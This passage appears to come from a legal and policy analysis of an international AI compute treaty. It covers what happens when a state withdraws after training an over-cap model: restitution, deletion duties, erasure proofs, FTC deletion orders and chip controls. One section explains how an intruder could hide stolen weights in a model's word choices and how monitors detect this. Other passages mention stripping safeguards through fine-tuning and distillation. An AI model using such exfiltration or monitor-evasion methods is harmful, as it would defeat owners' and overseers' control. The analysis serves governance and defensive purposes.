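| If an outsider trains above the cap, the parties must meet within 30 days to decide on a joint response, which may include raising the cap for everyone. | Finke's members could respond only by leaving one at a time. |
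| The parties may use force against a former member only where the UN Charter allows it. | MIRI's Protective Actions claim a wider right than a treaty can create. |

Under this clause, State A's notice of 1 September would start a 12-month period. If the other parties complained the same day, the commission would have to rule by 31 October. If it found that A was still in breach because it had kept the model, and A dealt with the weights by 1 January, the remaining ten months would then run, and A could leave in early November if its chips were gone. A would owe at least $1.1 billion, because the clause doubles the cost of the part of the run above the cap, which was four-fifths of $700 million. The payment is only a minimum because a government that had gained a military lead might consider that amount a bargain.

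The United States and China would probably object most to losing their vote when they are accused of a breach. If negotiators let them keep it, either country could block the finding that stops its notice period, so the tribunal would need the power to make that finding instead.

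## Model weights made in breach: what can be undone after the state has left

From 2 March, the treaty no longer binds State A, which may train whatever it likes, but the model from last year's forbidden run is still on the laboratory's servers. State A's former partners want it to delete the model or pay for the harm the model does them. The treaty's wording determines which of these they can claim and on what ground. Deletion may not achieve anything, because anyone with access to the servers can copy the file in under an hour.

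### What each kind of ban leaves to claim

If the treaty bans only training, keeping the weights is not itself a breach, so the partners have to claim deletion as restitution from the start, and A's exit does not weaken that claim. If the treaty also bans holding and using such a model, they can demand deletion as cessation until 1 March, and after that only as restitution.

A ban on use as well as training still helps after the exit, because it makes losses easier to trace to a breach. Suppose a laboratory in State C loses customers to State A's model in October. If the treaty banned use, A broke it by serving those customers, but if it banned only training, A can argue that the loss came from a lawful decision to sell, months after the breach ended.

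| Claim | Ban on training only | Ban on training, holding and use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion before 1 March | Restitution | Cessation |
| Deletion after 1 March | Restitution | Restitution |
| Losses from A's use of the model before 1 March | Only if the claimant can trace them to the run | Yes, since the use was itself a breach |
| Losses from A's use of the model after 1 March | Only if the claimant can trace them to the run | Only if the claimant can trace them to the earlier breach |

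Article 35 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires restitution only "to the extent that" it is materially possible and not disproportionately burdensome. If A has published the weights, impossibility excuses it from recalling strangers' copies but not from deleting its own. A has to pay compensation for what it cannot undo. According to the commentary published by the United Nations, when one form of reparation is unavailable, the others, especially compensation, become "correspondingly more important". A would therefore gain no legal advantage by publishing the weights to make deletion impossible.

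The commentary, reproduced by the law students' association ILSA, links the exception for disproportionate burdens to a worry that full reparation could cripple a state. A would probably begin by citing the $700 million that the training run cost. But Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs, and at that rate A could replace the model for about $26 million after three years. If the other states mainly complain of a lost market lead, they would also gain less from deletion by then, and a tribunal might well prefer to award money. If they fear what the model can do, such as helping someone design a pathogen, its age makes little difference and the exception should not apply.

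### Making deletion a duty that outlasts the treaty

Negotiators can avoid these exceptions by making deletion an ordinary treaty duty as well as a remedy for breach. The International Law Commission observes that a state may have to restore an earlier situation even after a lawful activity, and that it becomes responsible if it fails to do so. A compute treaty could therefore require a party that has trained a model above the cap to delete every copy it controls, and forbid it to use or transfer the model. The treaty would also have to state that these duties continue after withdrawal.

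Under such a clause, A would still be in breach on 2 March if it had kept the file. Because the obligation would still be in force, a tribunal could order A to comply. The Hao tribunal and the ICJ in Iran's case both refused to order compliance with obligations that had expired. The exceptions in Article 35 would not help A, because they limit restitution and do not affect the original duty. A might object that a right to leave should release it from all its obligations, but Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to agree otherwise, and A would have accepted the clause when it joined.

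### Putting a price on the model

Compensation covers what the other states lost, so State A's profits from the model are at most evidence of those losses. The most obvious loss is in sales. If the laboratory in State C lost $20 million of profit a month during A's 14-month lead, State C could claim $280 million. It would have to show that the customers would otherwise have bought from its laboratory rather than from a third company, which would be hard in a market where new models appear every few weeks.

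Governments may find it easier to recover what they spent in response, because they would have invoices for it. This could include the cost of testing A's model for dangerous abilities or protecting their networks against it. In 2018 the ICJ awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 over Nicaragua's unlawful works on its territory, and more than half of that was for Costa Rica's expenses. The costs would have to follow directly from the breach, though, so a government that had already planned to improve its cyber defences could not recover the full cost of the programme from A.

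Neither method puts a price on a lost military lead, so for that the others would need a fixed minimum payment in the treaty.

Satisfaction might be unusually useful here, because under the Commission's commentary it can include an inquiry into what went wrong as well as an apology. A could investigate the run and give the others its training records, its test results and a list of everyone who had received the weights. The others could then look for copies and prepare for what the model can do, even if A never deleted anything.

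### A file that copies in 14 minutes

State A could use its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model of two trillion parameters, as in the original scenario, or a model of 1.05 trillion parameters on more text, about 79 trillion tokens. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the smaller model's weights would take up 1.05 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so copying them would take 14 minutes.

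To run the model at a useful speed, its owner loads the weights into the memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them can hold the file with 70 gigabytes to spare. Fourteen is a bare minimum, because the model also needs working memory for each conversation it handles.

| Model and storage format | File size | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second | H100s needed to hold the weights |
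|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 14 |
| 2 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 4 TB | 53 minutes | 50 |
| 2 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 25 |
| 2 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 13 |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits usually costs some quality, but it brings even the larger model within reach of a very small cluster.

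MIRI's draft requires registration only for clusters larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, which was originally measured by computing power alone. A cheat could therefore have spread a training run over thousands of small, unregistered clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that its researchers responded by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. This nearly doubles the cost of evading registration this way and requires five times as many clusters.

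The memory limit was a response to secret training, but it also restricts which models can run on unregistered hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, the largest model that fits has just under 1.28 trillion parameters. A's smaller model fits, and running it on 16 chips leaves 230 gigabytes of working memory. So although the limit makes forbidden training take two years, it does not stop someone from running a forbidden model of this size the day they obtain it.

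However, they could run it only on a small scale. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, 16 H100s would generate at most 7,500 tokens a second, shared among all users, while A's 100,000 chips could generate about 47 million tokens a second.

Nuclear weapons and their materials are much easier to take away than model weights. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty while the other side's inspectors watched, and a government that wanted one back would have had to build it again. Inspectors with good enough records can also discover that a kilogram of plutonium has been taken from a store, because the store has a kilogram less, whereas copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

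### What a device can prove about its own memory

A device can prove that it has erased its own memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes the earliest software-only method, from 2010. An inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. The device must return a short code calculated from all of it, using the last bits to arrive as the key. It cannot begin the calculation until it has the key, so it has to store everything first, which overwrites whatever was there.

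In later methods, the inspector sends only a short starting value, which the device uses in a long calculation that fills its memory. The inspector then queries the device about the results. One such method can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. An outside computer might also secretly supply the answers, so in the newest methods the inspector times each reply to check that it came from the device.

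Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven methods on three small Texas Instruments processors of the kind found in household gadgets. All seven were feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds. The largest processor had 440 kilobytes of memory, and an H100 has about 180,000 times as much. Scaling up still looks possible in principle. If each of A's 12,500 servers had its own 10-gigabit connection, an inspector could fill every server's 640 gigabytes of chip memory in about nine minutes. Filling the hard drives would take far longer, and shredding them would be simpler and more convincing.

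All these proofs assume that the inspector knows how much memory the device has. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) calls this a limited form of deletion that depends on bounded memory. A server's operator could move the weights to a hidden drive, fill the declared memory with random data and pass the test.

A successful test also does not rule out copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, consider it impossible to prove that someone has deleted ordinary data, because the holder can copy it any number of times. *Proving Erasure* (2019) points out that copying leaves no mark on the original for an inspector to find. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) applies the same reasoning to European and Californian privacy law and concludes that cryptography cannot enforce a duty to delete against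 a dishonest company; the same limit applies to a dishonest government.

Quantum physics allows an exception, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and a holder who measures it in the right way destroys the information it carried. The measurement results then serve as a certificate of deletion. Chung and colleagues have made this much more efficient, so that a long message needs only slightly more quantum bits than it has ordinary bits. A's smaller model would still need more than 8.4 trillion quantum bits, far beyond any existing machine. The data must also be protected before the holder receives it, but A's laboratory has had the weights as an ordinary file since it made them.

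A more practical idea is to control which models can run instead of which copies exist. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a way for a model's owner to prove, without revealing the weights, that it has removed certain information from the model. The method does not show that the owner has deleted the old version, but an operator could refuse to run any model without a valid proof, which would make an archived copy useless on that operator's machines. A treaty commission could apply the same rule to chips under its supervision, though not to chips that A had taken out of the agreement.

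### Watching what leaves the data centre

If inspectors cannot search the world for copies of the weights, they might instead show that none ever left the building. Researchers are working on the closely related problem of detecting an intruder who is smuggling a company's weights out of a server that answers users' questions. The intruder could hide the weights in the answers by making the server, whenever two words fit almost equally well, pick one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1.

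A second, trusted server can catch weights being smuggled out in a model's answers by answering the same question again and comparing the words. But small rounding differences between machines also change a word now and then. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calculates how likely each such change is and uses this to set an upper bound on how much an intruder could smuggle out. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) add up weak evidence over many answers, so that even slow theft eventually becomes detectable. Their method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level, provided that the servers behave as they did during calibration. They tested it on four models, including against an intruder who changes words only where the model's top choices were nearly tied.

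The more traffic a data centre sends out, the faster an intruder can smuggle out the weights. If the intruder hid one bit in every token, smuggling out 1.05 terabytes would take about 35 years through a cluster of 16 H100s, but two days through A's whole data centre. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends a strict limit on outgoing data, which would help, although an intruder can compress the weights first.

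These methods protect an owner that wants to stop its weights from leaving the site. State A's government controls the site and could have an official carry out a copy on a hard drive. Traffic records would support a claim that no copies exist only if someone outside A's control had kept them since before the training run. No such records exist, because A trained its model in secret. Inspectors admitted during the notice period could watch A's technicians wipe every drive on the site and still not know whether copies had left over the summer.

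### Release, theft and distillation

State A could also publish the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that each of those models took at least four times the training compute that MIRI's draft allows. Publishing the weights before 1 March would be a further breach if the treaty bans the transfer of forbidden models, as Miotti's draft does, but not if it bans only training. Publishing them after 1 March would be lawful under either treaty, unless a duty concerning the model continued after the exit.

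MIRI's draft treats models published before the agreement as impossible to recall and limits only their further training, to 10²³ FLOP. The same approach applies to a model that a departing member publishes. The limit would not bind that member after it left, but it would bind everyone in the remaining countries who had downloaded the model.

A limit of 10²³ FLOP would prevent a major upgrade to A's smaller model but still allow it to be repurposed. That much compute is enough to train it on about 16 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the original 79 trillion but plenty to teach it new behaviors or remove its safeguards. Changing all the weights would also require around 210 H100s, because training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and members would have to register a cluster of that size. Lighter methods, which train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged,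 need little more memory than running the model.

Theft raises a different legal question, because somebody else's act comes between A's breach and the harm. In March 2023 an unknown person put the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after the company started sharing them with approved researchers. If a criminal group stole A's weights and used them to attack hospitals in State C, A would say the thieves were responsible. C could answer that there would have been no model to steal if A had kept its promise not to train it. That answer seems fair, but a tribunal might still find the link between the breach and the harm too remote, particularly if A had guarded the weights well. Negotiators could settle the point by making the party that trained a forbidden model liable for harm done with any copy.

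Through distillation, a developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers without having its weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, which it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. If each example averaged 5,000 tokens, training the largest model on one pass through them would have taken about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft.

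Outsiders can also train models on another model's answers, which they can collect through a public service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it illustrates how a company that sells access to a model can lose some of the model's value even if nobody copies the weights. If A sold access to its model between June and March, deleting the weights would not affect any models that customers had trained on its answers. Such models are usually weaker than the original, and they share none of its weights, so an investigator could not identify them by comparing files.

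### Deletion orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has already ordered companies to destroy models. It started with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The 2019 order covered any algorithms or equations that came wholly or partly from that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). By the time of its two settlements with Amazon, over Ring cameras and children's voice recordings, the FTC had used the remedy in five cases, CyberScoop reported.

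The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum shows how such an order works. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information collected from the app's users. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. He contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept what they had built with the data.

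The FTC checks compliance mostly through documents and interviews. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and submit a sworn compliance report a year later. It also had to keep records, produce them within ten days of an FTC request, and let officials interview any employee who agreed to talk. FTC staff may also pose as customers. The order lasts for at least 20 years, and violating it can lead to civil penalties. The order includes no technical test for hidden copies because none exists.

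This approach works because a company's managers can go to prison for lying. It would be weaker against State A, which decides whom to prosecute at home. But a treaty could require the laboratory's directors to swear that they had deleted the model, and require every party to criminalise false statements to the commission, wherever they were made. Directors who had lied would then risk prosecution if they travelled to countries still in the treaty, even after A had left. An engineer who knew of a secret copy could expose them, and it would be difficult to use a copy without the laboratory's engineers finding out.

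A treaty could borrow the "in whole or in part" wording to cover distilled models. That wording would need some limit, because answers from popular models spread over the internet and end up in the training data of developers who never sought them. Requiring that the use be knowing and substantial would exempt those developers.

The Everalbum order also let the company keep material it needed to preserve as evidence, provided it listed what it kept and destroyed it within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ended. State A's partners would face the same conflict between destroying material and preserving evidence, because the weights are among their best evidence. Inspectors can count the parameters in the file, and they can use a reference copy to recognise other copies, even ones that have had moderate further training. The tribunal could hold one encrypted copy until it had ruled and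 then destroy it. A similar duty already appears in the version of MIRI's draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, which requires members to hand over saved copies of monitored models on request.

The FTC may be moving away from the remedy. In 2026 it settled a case against the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas without requiring them to delete any data. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes FTC official Mark Meador as saying that all options remain open but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Meanwhile, other regulators and private litigants have taken it up, and *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how they have extended it well beyond unlawfully collected data.

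### What the other parties can still control

A's former partners cannot reach every copy of the weights, but they can restrict the hardware needed to run them. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country outside the agreement. They would still let it rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also end those rentals and cut off access to their AI models. AI chips typically last only a few years. If A's chips wore out evenly over five years and it could not replace them, it would lose 20,000 chips a year.

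These controls work much better on large clusters than on small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which kinds of enforcement fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. It finds that tracking new chips from the factory holds up well, because so few companies make them, and that finding hidden sites fails first. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but a cluster of 16 uses roughly a six-hundredth of that power. The paper also reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. The other 4.5 million would be enough for some 280,000 clusters of 16.

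A surviving ban on *using* the model would therefore be hard to police. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that claims about every use of a model are difficult to verify, even with inspectors inside the data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared clusters through suppliers' records, satellite images and inspections, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. Monitoring could still stop A from running its model for millions of users in a member country's data centres.

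Control over their own markets gives the other parties more influence over the laboratory than over its government. They can bar services based on the forbidden model and refuse public contracts to any company that offers them. They can also suspend trade protections for A's companies as a countermeasure. A laboratory that earns much of its income abroad might then delete the model, or at least stop selling it, even against its government's wishes. These measures would have little effect on a military laboratory with no foreign customers.

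A owes compensation for the training run however many copies of the weights exist, and even if none can be found. The losses may be larger if the weights spread more widely. The claimants do need to prove that the run took place, so training records matter more to them than a certificate of deletion.

### Does copying make the claim worthless?

A sceptic would say that A has come out ahead. Nobody can take its model away, a tribunal may need years to set compensation, and A may never pay it. Deletion would be a formality, because A's intelligence service would keep a copy. If governments expect this, liability that survives withdrawal will not deter them from breaking the cap, and the parties that complied will have given up their lead for nothing.

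This is largely right about deletion, but it overstates how long the model stays valuable. A used five times the computing the cap allowed. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the remaining parties can train an equally capable model within the cap about 18 months after A finished. That would be in November, less than nine months after A left. By then A's advantage would have to come from newer models, which depend on chips.

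The answer is weaker under a treaty that also restricts research on better training methods, as MIRI's draft does. If the restrictions worked, the other parties would catch up much more slowly, and a forbidden model would keep its lead for years. A treaty that slows research therefore needs heavier penalties for a breach than one that only limits computing.

A model's ageing also helps only when the harm is a loss of relative position. If A's model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will still be able to in ten years, probably on cheaper hardware. Fourteen chips may be enough for that kind of harm, and neither export controls nor compensation would protect much against it. Scher and colleagues accept this, and argue that governments must stop before anyone trains such a system, because otherwise they would have to control every use of it as well.

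A's ability to compete commercially and militarily with its model depends largely on whether it keeps its hardware. With 100,000 chips, A can use the model across its economy and armed forces the day after it leaves, while with 16 it can serve only an office. If A's partners can't secure everything during the six months of notice, they should prioritize the chips and training records over the weights. They should still demand that A delete the weights and swear that it has done so, because asking takes little effort and A's engineers could report a false oath.
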